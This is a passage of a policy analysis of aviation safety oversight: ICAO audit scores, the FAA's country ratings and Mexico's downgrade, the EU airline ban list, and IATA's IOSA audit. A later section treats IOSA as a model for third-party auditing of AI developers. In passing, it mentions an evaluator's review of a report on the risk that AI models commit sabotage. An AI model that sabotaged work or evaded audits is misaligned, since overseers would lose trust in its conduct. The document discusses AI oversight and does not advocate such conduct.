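Nigeria also shows that a state can have a high overall score and an immediate safety risk at the same time. ICAO raised a significant safety concern there after the same validation mission that produced a score above 91 per cent, one of the better scores in the world. Nigeria had closed the concern by November, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Scores 91.30 Percent in Icao Safety Audit As Keyamo Commends Nama* (2026). ICAO has partly addressed this problem by calculating two further scores for each state, though these do not change the overall score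 that ministers quote. One covers the three implementation elements, and the other covers "priority" questions, those with the greatest effect on flight safety.

Audit results are hard to adjust for compliance that exists only on paper. In air navigation, auditors often found that regulators had written their technical guidance to mirror ICAO's protocol questions. Inspectors can learn from such guidance that something needs checking, but usually not how to check it or what a good result looks like. The guidance could satisfy an auditor who asks whether it exists but be of little use at an airport.

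To probe further, ICAO has included questions in its audits since 1 August 2026 on how regulators oversee safety management in airlines and other companies. Before then, it trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish processes that people use from those that exist only on paper. ICAO had earlier tried grading states on the maturity of their own safety programmes, but it chose to mark the new questions "satisfactory" or "not satisfactory" for consistency with the rest. Auditors must give one of these two marks even when a regulator has partly succeeded, so the results depend heavily on their individual judgement.

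States can also postpone the audit. Ten activities were postponed at states' request between 2022 and 2024, and there were seven postponements in 2025 alone. Late requests are the most disruptive, since ICAO often cannot prepare another state in time to take the slot. ICAO now wants at least 120 days' notice and invites states that give less to pay the costs it cannot recover. If a state keeps resisting, ICAO may send it a mandatory information request and eventually raise a significant safety concern. The programme's annual plan lists each postponement and the reason for it, but only member states can read the plan, so the government avoids public embarrassment.

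Delay matters because ICAO scores do not expire. ICAO carried out 36 full audits in the three years to the end of 2024, and at that rate of twelve a year it would need sixteen years to visit every member once. Partial audits and validation missions update some results in between, but a validation mission concentrates on the questions that a state failed last time, so it can easily raise a score and will seldom lower it. Nigeria's 95.16 per cent presumably still includes the 71 answers that auditors accepted in 2023.

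A state's score can change a lot between full audits. Among states that ICAO audited more than once between 2014 and 2024, scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. ICAO interprets this as a tendency to improve with each audit. The figures it gave the Assembly for 2022 to 2024 alone are less encouraging. Scores rose in 25 cases, by an average of 11.16 points, and fell in 17, by an average of 16.98, so the overall average barely changed. A government that relies on a ten-year-old score to decide whether to trust a foreign regulator could be wrong by 15 or 20 points in either direction, though these figures don't show whether a difference of that size affects accidents.

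Serkan Simitcioglu took charge of the programme in February 2026 after running the airline industry's own audit. He said in ICAO's newsletter that there was a clear need to explore time limits for old results, though ICAO had taken no decision. Early in 2026 ICAO set up a study group to review the programme. Its members come from thirteen states, two European Union bodies and the Eastern Caribbean authority, and it plans to meet between September 2026 and May 2027. It will consider how the audits could measure outcomes better and be more useful to small states, and whether to change the deadlines for corrective action.

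A time limit on audit scores would make clear that old scores may no longer be accurate, but ICAO would need enough auditors to replace them before they lapsed. If scores lapsed after ten years and ICAO still completed only twelve full audits a year, about 120 states would have a valid score at any one time, and more than 70 would have none.

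## How states shut out airlines from poorly supervised countries

A government that distrusts another country's oversight can't always refuse that country's airlines, because it has usually promised to let them fly certain routes. It needs legal grounds, which start with Article 33 of the Chicago Convention.

Britain has to recognise Kenyan licences only if Kenya's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. The convention does not explicitly give Britain a right to refuse recognition if they fall short, but such a right is hardly necessary because scheduled services already need Britain's permission.

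The condition concerns a country's requirements, and a country can have excellent requirements and nobody to enforce them. Its government could argue that Article 33 still protects its licences. Governments have dealt with this problem in air services agreements, the bilateral treaties in which they grant each other routes. The safety clause in the standard American agreement covers how a country administers its standards, so good laws alone don't satisfy it. Either side can request consultations about the other's standards. If it then finds that the other does not effectively maintain and administer standards equal to ICAO's minimum, it gives notice of what has to change. If the other side fails to act within a reasonable time, the complaining government may withhold, limit or revoke the permission of that side's airlines to operate. In urgent cases it can do so before any consultation.

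### The American ratings

The United States began rating foreign aviation regulators after a Colombian airliner, Avianca flight 52, ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, New York, on 25 January 1990, killing 73 people. The crash raised questions about how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, supervised foreign airlines. That December the newspaper *Newsday* ran a five-part series on the poor safety record of some of them. In 1992 the FAA set up the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) to carry out the ratings.

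The programme rates countries, not airlines. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, FAA assessors use the same eight critical elements as ICAO's auditors. They check crew licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness against ICAO's minimum standards instead of the FAA's own rules.

A country in Category 1 licenses and oversees its airlines in accordance with ICAO standards, and a country in Category 2 does not. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* name five deficiencies that lead to Category 2:

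- The country lacks the necessary laws or regulations.
- Its aviation authority lacks expertise, resources or organisation.
- The authority's technical staff lack training or qualifications.
- Inspectors have inadequate guidance.
- The authority keeps poor records and does too little continuing surveillance.

If a country has no rating, the FAA assesses it once one of its airlines applies to fly to the United States or to join a code-share, an arrangement in which an American airline sells seats on the foreign airline's flights under its own name and flight number. For countries already in Category 1, the FAA analyses the risks at least once a year and reassesses those that worry it most. Its policy statement in the Federal Register (2022) gives the warning signs, which include unresolved safety problems, complaints from other regulators, bad ICAO findings and the time since the last assessment.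 A reassessment then goes through these steps:

1. The FAA may raise its concerns informally. If the country does not resolve them, the FAA formally notifies it of a reassessment.
2. Once it has notified the country, the FAA limits the country's flights to the United States, and its code-shares with American airlines, to current levels.
3. The foreign regulator completes a checklist, which is voluntary, and the assessors carry out their review.
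4. The FAA sends its findings, and the country can submit evidence that it has corrected them. The two sides go through the findings one by one, mark each as open or closed, and sign a record.
5. The FAA assigns the category. A country in Category 2 receives a corrective action plan and can ask for a new assessment when it is ready.

The limit in the second step dates from 2022 and affects a country before the FAA has made its decision. The FAA says the limit protects travellers in the meantime and lets it work without outside pressure to delay.

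Airlines from a Category 2 country that already serve the United States may continue at current levels while the FAA watches them more closely, but they can't expand or change their services, and American airlines must stop code-sharing on their flights. Those that don't yet serve the United States cannot start. In both cases the FAA makes an exception if the airline hires an aircraft together with its crew (a wet lease) from an American airline or from a Category 1 country's airline that has its own permission to serve the United States. This makes sense because a competent regulator then supervises the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

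ICAO's scores never expire, but in the FAA's experience, an assessment is unreliable after two years unless the agency has kept working with the country's regulator, for example because the country's airlines fly to the United States. The FAA therefore removes inactive countries from its ratings list after two years, rather than four as it did before. It also considers ICAO audit information of limited value after two years.

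### Mexico's downgrade

The FAA reassessed Mexico's aviation regulator between October 2020 and February 2021 and moved the country to Category 2 on 25 May 2021. The FAA's announcement, *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021), mentioned "several areas of non-compliance" without naming them. Travel Off Path, a travel website, reported about two dozen findings, four of which Mexico had resolved before the decision.

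Simple Flying's *The FAA Downgrades Mexico's Air Safety Rating* (2021) noted that this was Mexico's second downgrade. The first, in 2010, lasted about four months. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. downgrades Mexico air safety rating, offers assistance* reported that Carlos Morán, a deputy transport minister, hoped to recover the rating in less than three months this time. The short first downgrade may explain the government's optimism, but the recovery took almost 28 months.

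During that time Mexican airlines could add no new services or routes to the United States. The timing was bad for them, because travel was recovering from the pandemic and Mexico had been the most common foreign destination for American air travellers in April 2021. US airlines could still add flights to Mexico and take the growth that their Mexican competitors could not. US airlines also had to take their names and codes off Mexican airlines' flights, which hurt Aeromexico in particular because Delta had been selling seats on its flights.

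Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, said "This is not about Aeromexico" and that the decision concerned the Mexican regulator's procedures, according to AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico's Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021). If he was right, a competent airline was penalized for its government's failings. That is hard on the airline, but the rating works by giving Aeromexico and its competitors a strong reason to press the Mexican government for a better regulator. The FAA has no authority over that government.

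The FAA sent experts to Mexico several times over two years under technical assistance agreements to help fix its safety oversight, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). IATA (2023) also credited the transport ministry, the regulator, the Mexican Congress and the industry. Mexico returned to Category 1 on 14 September 2023.

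The improvement may not have lasted. The FAA assessed Mexico again in August 2026, and El Financiero's *EU evalúa de nuevo a la AFAC* (2026) reported that budget cuts and a shortage of qualified staff had revived fears of a downgrade. The FAA reviewed 339 items and made 21 observations, according to Quadratín México's *La aviación mexicana recibe informe de la FAA con 21 observaciones* (2026). It called for updated rules and manuals and for stronger training, inspection and staffing. ICAO's scoring method would give Mexico about 94 per cent for 21 failures out of 339 items. The FAA does not average results, so Mexico could still lose Category 1 if it leaves findings unresolved.

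The government responded quickly with plans to raise the regulator's budget and hire 100 operational staff, as *México refuerza regulador aéreo tras auditoría de seguridad de EU* (Na'a, 2026) reported in October. But officials have admitted that the same failings have recurred in audits for 15 years, according to *¿Adiós a la categoría 1?* (El Financiero, 2026). The FAA's auditors planned to return from 16 to 18 December, and the result is due in February 2027. The threat of exclusion has repeatedly led Mexico to repair its regulator, but Mexico has not kept up the funding after the threat receded.

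### The EU air safety list

The European Union bans airlines by name under Regulation 2111/2005 and published its first list in 2006. The regulation also gives passengers the right to know which airline will actually operate their flight. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Community list "Black list"* reproduces the regulation and the later rules that implement it.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which airlines go on the list. It takes advice from the Air Safety Committee, which it chairs and which consists of aviation experts from the member states. The committee normally meets two or three times a year, according to the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*, with special procedures for emergencies. Any member state can ask for the list to be updated.

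Under the regulation's common criteria, the Commission considers whether there is verified evidence of serious safety deficiencies at an airline, whether the airline is able and willing to correct them, and whether its national regulator is able and willing to make it do so. If the fault lies mainly with the airline, the Commission adds that airline to the ban list. If the regulator cannot be trusted, the Commission can ban every airline the country certifies, including those it does not know by name.

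A listed airline may not fly to, from or over the EU. Bans can also be partial. For example, Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo may use only certain aircraft, according to Euro Weekly News' *Which airlines you should not fly with in 2026, according to EU* (2026). *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why?* (Delpero, 2026) explains that the Commission can also list airlines that do not fly to Europe, to warn travellers elsewhere.

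Much of the evidence about individual airlines comes from ramp inspections, which are checks on foreign aircraft parked between flights. European inspectors follow a common format and enter their results in a shared database, so a pattern of faults shows up even if the airline lands in a different country each time. They raise serious irregularities with both the airline and its regulator. If a fault affects safety immediately, they can require a repair before the aircraft leaves. The inspections are only spot checks, however, so a clean result does not show that the regulator supervises the airline properly.

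Airlines from outside the EU also need a safety authorisation from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to fly there commercially. In December 2024 the Commission added Air Tanzania to the EU air safety list over concerns that had also led EASA to refuse it this authorisation, according to AviTrader's *European Commission updates EU air safety list, banns Air Tanzania within EU* (2024).

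The 48th update to the EU Air Safety List, in June 2026, removed all Kyrgyz airlines and added Air Express Algeria, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). That left 154 banned airlines. Kurzy.cz's reprint of the press release, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, shows that 126 of these are on the list because the authorities in 16 countries supervise them inadequately.

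### Rating countries or banning airlines

| | US ratings | EU list |
|---|---|---|
| What officials judge | A country's oversight | An airline, or the oversight of all airlines in a country |
| Airlines already flying there | Continue at current levels | Stop, apart from any permitted aircraft |
| Overflight | Unaffected by the rating | Banned |
| Countries whose airlines do not fly there | Usually unrated | Can be listed |
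| Who decides | The FAA | The Commission, on advice from national experts |
| Latest count | 4 of 84 entries in Category 2 (April 2025) | 154 airlines banned (June 2026) |

The two systems are more similar than they appear. The EU bans airlines, but about four-fifths of the airlines on its list are there because their national regulators supervise them poorly. The main difference is that the EU can treat an airline differently from others in its country. It banned Air Express Algeria without banning Algeria's other airlines, and it has exempted individual airlines, such as Angola's TAAG, from bans on their countries.

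Exempting individual airlines is fairer to well-run ones, but it may put less pressure on governments. A country's largest airline often has the most influence over ministers, and if it can win its own exemption, it has less reason to demand a better regulator for every airline. The American rating allows no such exemptions, so an airline can get around it only by hiring another company's aircraft and crews.

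### Whether exclusion improves oversight

As evidence for its programme, the FAA compares its first assessments, which found deficiencies in two-thirds of the regulators, with the position in 2022, when 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1. The share was 95 per cent in the FAA's list dated 18 April 2025, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

These figures probably exaggerate the effect. The FAA assesses a new country only when one of its airlines wants access to the American market, and it removes countries from its list after two years with no flights, code-shares or significant dealings with the FAA. A country that stops seeking access to the American market therefore disappears from the statistics instead of counting as a failure. The list has 84 entries, while ICAO has 193 members. ICAO also began its own audits in 1999, so some of the improvement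 might have happened without the American rating. A fair test would compare downgraded countries with similar ones that kept their rating over the same years.

Individual cases are better evidence of how exclusion works than of how often it works. Costa Rica fell to Category 2 in May 2019 and regained Category 1 after reassessments in 2020 and a meeting in January 2021, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Upgrades Costa Rica's Safety Assessment Rating*. ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* reported that Kyrgyzstan's regulator suspended the operating certificates of five airlines, leaving only seven active, as part of its effort to end the EU ban. ICAO's audits find that regulators are worst at taking action against their own countries' airlines, so the suspensions are good evidence that the ban changed behaviour. But the ban had been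 in place for 20 years, and the Kyrgyz government evidently found it bearable for most of that time, perhaps because its airlines could still fly to countries outside the EU.

Exclusion can also work through passengers, if they avoid listed airlines. In a survey that the Commission published with its June update, only 8 per cent of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. But people do not always do what they tell a pollster, and although half had heard of the list, only 12 per cent said they checked it before flying. This hardly matters for flights to Europe, which listed airlines cannot operate anyway. For connecting flights in Asia or Africa, the list is only a warning, and most travellers will probably never see it.

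### Complaints about the ratings and bans

Excluded countries have reason to suspect political motives, because a government that restricts foreign airlines for safety reasons also shields its own from competition. The 2026 safety audit of Mexico overlapped with a dispute over market access, and it would be difficult to convince a Mexican airline that the two were unrelated. According to CAPA's *Mexican carriers continue to face uncertainty on transborder routes*, the US Department of Transportation had lifted restrictions on Mexican airlines' flights from Mexico City by November, while the FAA, which is part of the department, was still conducting its audit.

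There is some evidence against political bias. The FAA has downgraded friendly countries, including Israel. International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel's aviation safety rating to Category 1* reported the restoration of Israel's rating. The European Commission based its June update to the EU's list of banned airlines on the unanimous opinion of the member states' experts, who work for governments with different trading partners. Three-quarters of Europeans trust the EU to keep politics and economics out of the list, but their own airlines are not the ones it bans. The better safeguard is that both systems apply ICAO's standards, so an excluded country can at least argue about the evidence rather than whose rules are right.

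The American programme also duplicates much of ICAO's work. A regulator that is already short of inspectors may have to use their time showing the same laws, training records and inspection reports to two sets of auditors. India, which ICAO also audits, was due for an FAA review from 16 to 20 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FAA's Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026).

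The overlap is harder to criticise because ICAO's results are not current, and ICAO publishes percentages without saying which score is good enough to let an airline in. ICAO and the FAA can also reach different conclusions. At the end of 2024, ICAO had open significant safety concerns about both Russia and Ecuador, but the following April the FAA had Russia in Category 2 and Ecuador in Category 1. These results don't necessarily conflict, because ICAO also audits areas that the FAA's ratings leave out, such as airports and air traffic control. But a traveller who saw both would struggle to interpret them.

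Poor and small countries have the strongest complaint. Besides Russia, the Category 2 entries in April 2025 were Bangladesh, Venezuela and the Eastern Caribbean states that share a regulator. The American rules are also harder on newcomers. If two countries have equally weak regulators, the one whose airlines already fly to the United States keeps those flights, while the other is shut out. Wet leases are a partial remedy, but an airline that pays another to fly for it gains little experience of its own.

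A regulator's lack of money doesn't make passengers any safer, and this usual argument justifies keeping the airline out, but exclusion doesn't give the country any inspectors. FAA experts helped Mexico recover from its downgrade. Under the 2022 policy, such help with a corrective action plan requires an agreement between the two governments, so a country can be downgraded without receiving it.

### When regulators accept each other's approvals

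Governments can also reward good oversight by accepting more foreign approvals than the treaty requires. Article 33 lets foreign-registered aircraft in, but it does not require the FAA to accept a European design approval when an American airline wants to buy an Airbus and register it in the United States. Without a further agreement, the FAA would have to examine the whole design itself.

A bilateral aviation safety agreement avoids most of that work. The two regulators compare their rules and examine how each applies them, then draw up procedures for which approvals each will accept and where it will make extra checks. The agreement between the United States and the EU, signed in 2008 and in force since 2011, first covered aircraft designs, parts and repair stations, and the two sides later extended it to areas such as pilot licensing. The United States now lets a repair station in Germany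 work on American aircraft largely on the basis of European supervision.

Each side still makes its own judgements. After two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, EASA carried out its own review of the redesigned aircraft and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Under the 2022 policy, the FAA stops accepting approvals from a country's regulator under any such agreement as soon as it notifies the country of a reassessment. If the country exports aircraft parts to the United States, its factories as well as its airlines can therefore lose business before the FAA has decided on a rating.

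## The airline industry's own safety audit

An airline that sells seats on a foreign partner's flights needs to know whether that partner is safe. ICAO's audits and the American ratings don't show this, because both assess governments. In September 1998 Swissair flight 111 crashed off Nova Scotia, killing everyone on board, including 53 Americans who had bought their tickets under a code-share with Delta. According to FlightGlobal's *Codeshare audits and runway safety ‘not good enough’*, the United States introduced code-share audits in response to the crash. From 2000 it required American airlines to audit the safety of their foreign partners, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2005).

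US Airways had 28 international code-share partners around 2010, according to Morell's *Airline Perspective of IOSA*, and a foreign airline with several American partners could face several audits of the same maintenance records. To avoid this duplication, IATA, the airlines' trade body, had industry experts write one set of standards in 2002 and 2003. Aviation Metric's *Turkish Airlines, Air Peace Ink Bilateral SPA Interline Agreement* dates the first IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), of Qatar Airways, to September 2003. American airlines could then rely on a partner's IOSA result instead of auditing the partner again, which made it cheaper to meet a demand for audits that a government had in large part created.

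### How an airline gets on the registry

The IOSA manual contains 916 standards, according to IATA (2026). They cover eight areas, including flight operations, maintenance and cargo. Under IATA's *IOSA Program Manual (IPM)* (2024), they derive mainly from ICAO's annexes and IATA's own publications. If a standard draws on both European and American regulations, it follows the less stringent one, so IOSA sets a common minimum. IATA normally publishes a new edition each April and applies it from the following January, a much faster cycle than ICAO's.

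An airline has to show that it has written each requirement into its manuals and follows it in practice. Auditors read documents and watch real flights and simulator sessions. They used to work for outside audit organisations, and IATA's *IPM Ed12 Temporary Revision 3* (2020) barred an organisation from auditing the same airline twice in a row. Now only IATA conducts the audits. The airline pays IATA the full cost before work starts. ALTA, the Latin American airline association, put the price of a first audit at around $75,000 plus the auditors' travel. An airline may reject one proposed auditor without giving a reason.

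IATA adds a new airline to its public registry only after verifying that the airline has corrected every audit finding. Registration lasts 24 months and, unlike an ICAO score, lapses unless the airline goes through another audit and corrects the new findings before then. IATA can allow up to 120 extra days in extenuating circumstances, or accept a temporary fix for up to 180 days, and it notes either concession on the registry. Between audits, the airline has 30 days to report any accident, serious incident or sanction by a regulator. IATA can respond with an extra audit, a suspension or removal.

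IATA began changing its audit method in 2022. When an airline renews its registration, auditors now concentrate on the standards that matter most for that airline and for the industry's current risks, rather than giving every standard equal attention. IATA does not publish these priorities. Auditors also grade how well the airline's safety systems work, whereas ICAO's auditors mark each question pass or fail.

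According to IATA, auditors carried out 229 of these risk-based audits in 2025 and found, on average, twice as many failures as in conventional audits, even though they checked fewer standards. The old checklist probably missed many failures. But IATA also replaced the outside audit organisations during the change, so stricter auditors could explain some of the difference.

### Why airlines submit to it

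IATA has made registration a condition of membership since 2006, and the three global airline alliances require it too. An airline that loses its registration could therefore lose its place in an alliance and many of its code-shares. That risk is enough to make airlines register even when IATA has no other power over them. As of May 2026, the registry listed 449 airlines, 94 of which were not IATA members.

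Regulators add to the pressure. The FAA uses IOSA when it approves foreign code-share partners, and the EU's safety agency uses it when it authorises foreign airlines. IATA reported that 40 national authorities were using the audit to complement their own oversight by the end of 2025. The audit helps regulators with few inspectors because IOSA's auditors spend days inside the airline, whereas ICAO's auditors examine the government and European ramp inspectors see only a parked aircraft. It also lets a well-run airline in a country with poor oversight prove its quality to foreign partners.

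IOSA cannot replace state certification. An airline needs a government's operating certificate before it can apply for registration. If the government suspends the certificate, IATA suspends the registration, but an airline that IATA removes can legally keep flying. Passing the audit does not guarantee access to foreign markets either. IATA's *Annual Review 2026* (2026) lists Air Tanzania, which the EU banned in December 2024, as a member. IATA requires every member it can audit to be registered, so the airline has presumably passed the audit without satisfying EU regulators.

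A regulator can also rely on the audit too much. Under its guidelines, the FAA asks an American airline's safety director to state that a foreign partner complies. Flight Safety Foundation (2010) reported that United Airlines sent such statements instead of the audit reports, and that American accident investigators asked in 2010 whether private ownership of the audit could prevent officials from seeing safety information. GAO had already criticised the FAA's monitoring of code-share audits in 2005. FlightGlobal reported that officials had authorised code-shares 270 times without suspending one over known safety concerns. Airlines may have dropped weak partners before applying, but the FAA could not be sure without reading the audits carefully.

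### Whether registered airlines are safer

Registered airlines have fewer accidents per flight than unregistered ones. The table gives accidents per million flights, with figures from IATA for 2022 and 2025 and from AirlineRatings' *Understanding IOSA* for 2024.

| Year | Registered airlines | Unregistered airlines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.70 | 2.82 | 4.0 |
| 2024 | 0.92 | 1.70 | 1.8 |
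| 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 | 2.6 |

The ratio fluctuates because accidents are rare. In 2025 the world's airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights. The published rates imply that registered airlines had about 30 of them in 30.5 million flights, and unregistered airlines about 21 in 8.2 million. Five fewer accidents would have cut the unregistered rate from 2.55 accidents per million flights to about 1.9.

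These figures can't show that the audit makes airlines safer, although IATA describes it as "demonstrated to improve safety performance". Safe airlines may be more likely to join because they can afford the fee and already keep good manuals. Accident rates also vary by aircraft type and region. IATA reports that in 2025 turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights and jets had 1.03, while African operators had 7.86 and North Asian operators had 0.16. If unregistered airlines fly more turboprops or more often come from regions with high accident rates, they will look worse even if the audit has no effect.

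The 2025 figures give another reason for doubt. Cyprus Mail's *Flying remains the safest form of long distance travel* (2026) gives separate rates for IATA members (0.72 accidents per million flights) and non-members (3.09). Those rates imply about 21 accidents in 29 million flights for members. Subtracting these from the totals for registered airlines leaves about nine accidents in 1.5 million flights for registered airlines outside IATA, or roughly six per million. That is more than double the rate for unregistered airlines.

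The estimate is rough because it assumes that every member is registered, when a few are not. Nine accidents in one year are far too few to show that the audit is useless. But if the audit accounted for most of the difference in safety, registered non-members should have safety records closer to those of members, and in 2025 they did not.

Some of the bias may instead make IOSA look less effective than it is, because some unregistered airlines have also been audited. Flight Safety Foundation reported around 2010 that American airlines typically conducted their own, similar audits of partners that were not registered.

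A fair test would follow the same airlines before and after they joined and compare them with similar airlines that stayed out. The 2006 membership rule would be a good case to study, because it pushed existing members to register whether or not they wanted to. IATA's fact sheet gives only the raw rates and cites no such study.

The rates also count every accident equally, and most accidents are not fatal. The most common type in 2025 was the tail strike, in which the rear of the aircraft hits the runway. The year's deadliest crash killed 241 people on board a flight operated by Air India, an IATA member.

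### IATA's conflicts of interest

IATA represents airlines, sells them the audit and decides whether they pass. Every member of its board except the director general runs or chairs an airline or airline group. Airlines that undergo the audit also help supervise it. US Airways, for example, the tenth airline on the registry, sat on the IOSA oversight committee. IATA's rules limit conflicts of interest among individual auditors. They may not audit an airline if they have advised it on IOSA matters in the past two years, have a financial interest in it or have close relatives there. A separate quality team inside IATA also checks selected reports.

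When IATA took over the audits from outside organisations, it removed the incentive for auditors to compete by offering easier audits. But it worsened the conflict of interest in the industry auditing itself, because nobody outside IATA now conducts the audits and the rule that a different organisation had to do the next audit no longer applies.

Airlines have a motive to keep the audit rigorous, because they put their customers on each other's aircraft. Delta's customers died in an accident that Delta's maintenance and training could not have prevented. An airline that relies on IOSA to choose its partners has good reason to want other airlines audited strictly, though it might still prefer a lenient audit of itself.

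The industry's audit and ICAO's are closely linked. IATA tells its auditors which states ICAO has flagged for significant safety concerns. Serkan Simitcioglu, who now helps to run ICAO's audits of states, headed IOSA from 2014 until early 2026 and led its move to risk-based auditing. In his interview with ICAO, he said he wanted ICAO's programme to become more "risk-informed and data-driven" too. His experience is an asset to ICAO as it reviews its methods. It could also make ICAO more sympathetic to the industry's view of what a regulator should do, although he now audits governments rather than the airlines that were his clients.

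### An industry audit for AI developers

The closest thing to IOSA in AI is a scattered set of voluntary assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) surveyed these as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and the few with more access worked under confidential contracts negotiated separately with each developer. Evaluators tested models at a single point in time and seldom examined the company's security, management or safety culture. Developers could influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the evaluator published.

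Outsiders have reviewed safety work at a few AI companies. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models committing sabotage, and others reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's systems, somewhat as airlines audited their partners before 2003. But the two companies compete and neither sells the other's product, so neither has Delta's reason to insist on the result.

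An AI counterpart to IOSA would first need a shared manual. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had published some initial practices by then, but evaluators still had no common standard. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. They regard the METR review as one of the first examples of the lowest level and recommend the second level for the most advanced developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet technically feasible. IOSA's auditors have an easier task because they can watch a crew fly.

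The auditors would also need accreditation and some independence from their clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation programme and a separate body, modelled on the one that oversees company accountants in the United States, that could strike off bad auditors. They cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. This dependence would be a worse problem in AI than in aviation. IATA can lose one of 449 airlines without much damage, but an auditor with five developers as clients would lose a fifth of them by failing one.

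A 24-month registration would make little sense for AI, because a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. IOSA's reporting duty would suit AI better. An airline has to tell IATA when it adds a new type of aircraft, and a developer could similarly have to report a new model or a serious incident. Each report would trigger a new review.

Audits would have little effect unless somebody refused to deal with unaudited developers. A cloud company that offers another firm's model is in a position somewhat like Delta's and could require an audit before selling it. But an airline can usually find another partner, whereas a cloud company that drops one of the few leading models may lose customers to a rival that keeps it. Cloud companies would probably have to act together, or governments would have to move first, as the United States did in 2000. Brundage and colleagues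 recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI. Insurers could also offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, and one company has already proposed an underwriting standard for this.

National AI regulators could use these audits to decide which developers to inspect more closely, provided they can read the full reports and not just a certificate. If private auditors repeatedly found serious failures that a national regulator had missed, the results would also give an international body evidence about that regulator that it could not get from the regulator's own files.

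## What the aviation system has achieved and where it has failed

According to Boeing data cited by Flight Safety Foundation, jet airliners had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, when they were new, and fewer than five ten years later. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) gives a rate of 0.09 for 2025. Airbus counted three fatal accidents in 35.2 million jet flights that year. At the 1959 rate, there would have been more than 1,200.

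The fatal accident rate fell most steeply in the 1960s, three decades before ICAO began its audits. Since that decade, it has fallen roughly another fiftyfold. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) shows that the rate was 60 per cent lower in the past decade than in the one before, although departures rose by 22 per cent.

The figures for a single year depend heavily on who is counting. The table gives 2025 counts from ICAO, Boeing and IATA (2026). ICAO's count comes from Asian Aviation's *ICAO safety report spotlights aviation's progress and urgent challenge* (2026), and IATA's death toll comes from AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

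| Source | Flights covered | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Scheduled commercial flights, aeroplanes over 5.7 tonnes | 85 | 4 | 387 |
| IATA | Commercial flights, jets and turboprops | 51 | 8 | 394 |
| Boeing | Jets over 27 tonnes, except Chinese and Soviet or post-Soviet types | 36 | 3 | 83 |

Boeing and Airbus both leave out the year's worst accident, the crash of Air India flight 171, because investigators had not established its cause when the companies published. The crash killed 260 people, about two-thirds of the deaths in ICAO's count. ICAO covers only scheduled flights, so it presumably omits two fatal accidents involving chartered cargo jets that Boeing includes.

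ICAO reported that the fatal accident rate fell by 60 per cent in 2025, as the number of fatal accidents dropped from ten to four. Most of that drop could be luck. If the true average were seven a year, chance alone would produce four or fewer about one year in six, and ten or more about as often. Deaths vary even more from year to year. They rose from 72 in 2023 to 296 in 2024, according to ICAO (2025), and rose again in 2025 despite the drop in fatal accidents. IATA's average for 2021 to 2025, one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, is a better guide to the current risk.

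### The claim that accidents fell from 41 to 23

Flying has become much safer, but the accident counts that Trager and colleagues cite are poor evidence of it. They write that under ICAO, civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, "despite a many thousandfold increase in passengers carried", and they take this record as a reason to think that a similar regime is feasible for AI.

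The 23 accidents cannot be the full total, because ICAO counted 114 in 2019, according to AirlineRatings' *Aviation Safety Needs Renewed Focus*. Trager and colleagues took their figures from the Aviation Safety Network, a public database, and probably used a count of fatal accidents. The starting year is also odd, since it fell during a world war and ICAO did not become a permanent organisation until 1947. The growth in passengers looks exaggerated, as commonly cited estimates are about 9 million passengers in 1945 and 4.5 billion in 2019, roughly a five hundredfold increase.

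Correcting the comparison makes aviation's record look better, since the fall in accidents per flight is far more impressive than a fall from 41 to 23. But neither version shows how much of the improvement ICAO caused. Drawing on an interview with a senior British aviation safety official, Trager and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their paper that much of the direct effect on safety comes from national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports working together.

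### What made flying safer

Better aircraft account for much of the fall in fatal accidents. Airbus sorts jets into four generations, and the latest has fly-by-wire controls. A computer passes the pilot's commands to the wings and tail, and "flight envelope protection" stops the pilot from flying too slowly or banking too steeply. Averaged over ten years, fourth-generation jets had about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the third generation. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* credits envelope protection with helping to cut fatal accidents from loss of control by 91 per cent, and records no such accidents in fourth-generation jets in the past decade.

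Airbus has a commercial reason to credit the design, since its own aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025, according to its *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°*. Airlines that can afford new jets may also train their pilots better and come from countries with stronger regulators. Still, a threefold difference is large, and the accidents that almost disappeared are the kind the technology was meant to prevent.

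Regulators and ICAO's standards spread such technology to airlines that would not have bought it voluntarily. The credit is hard to divide between them. For example, ICAO made collision avoidance systems compulsory worldwide, but it was following an American rule.

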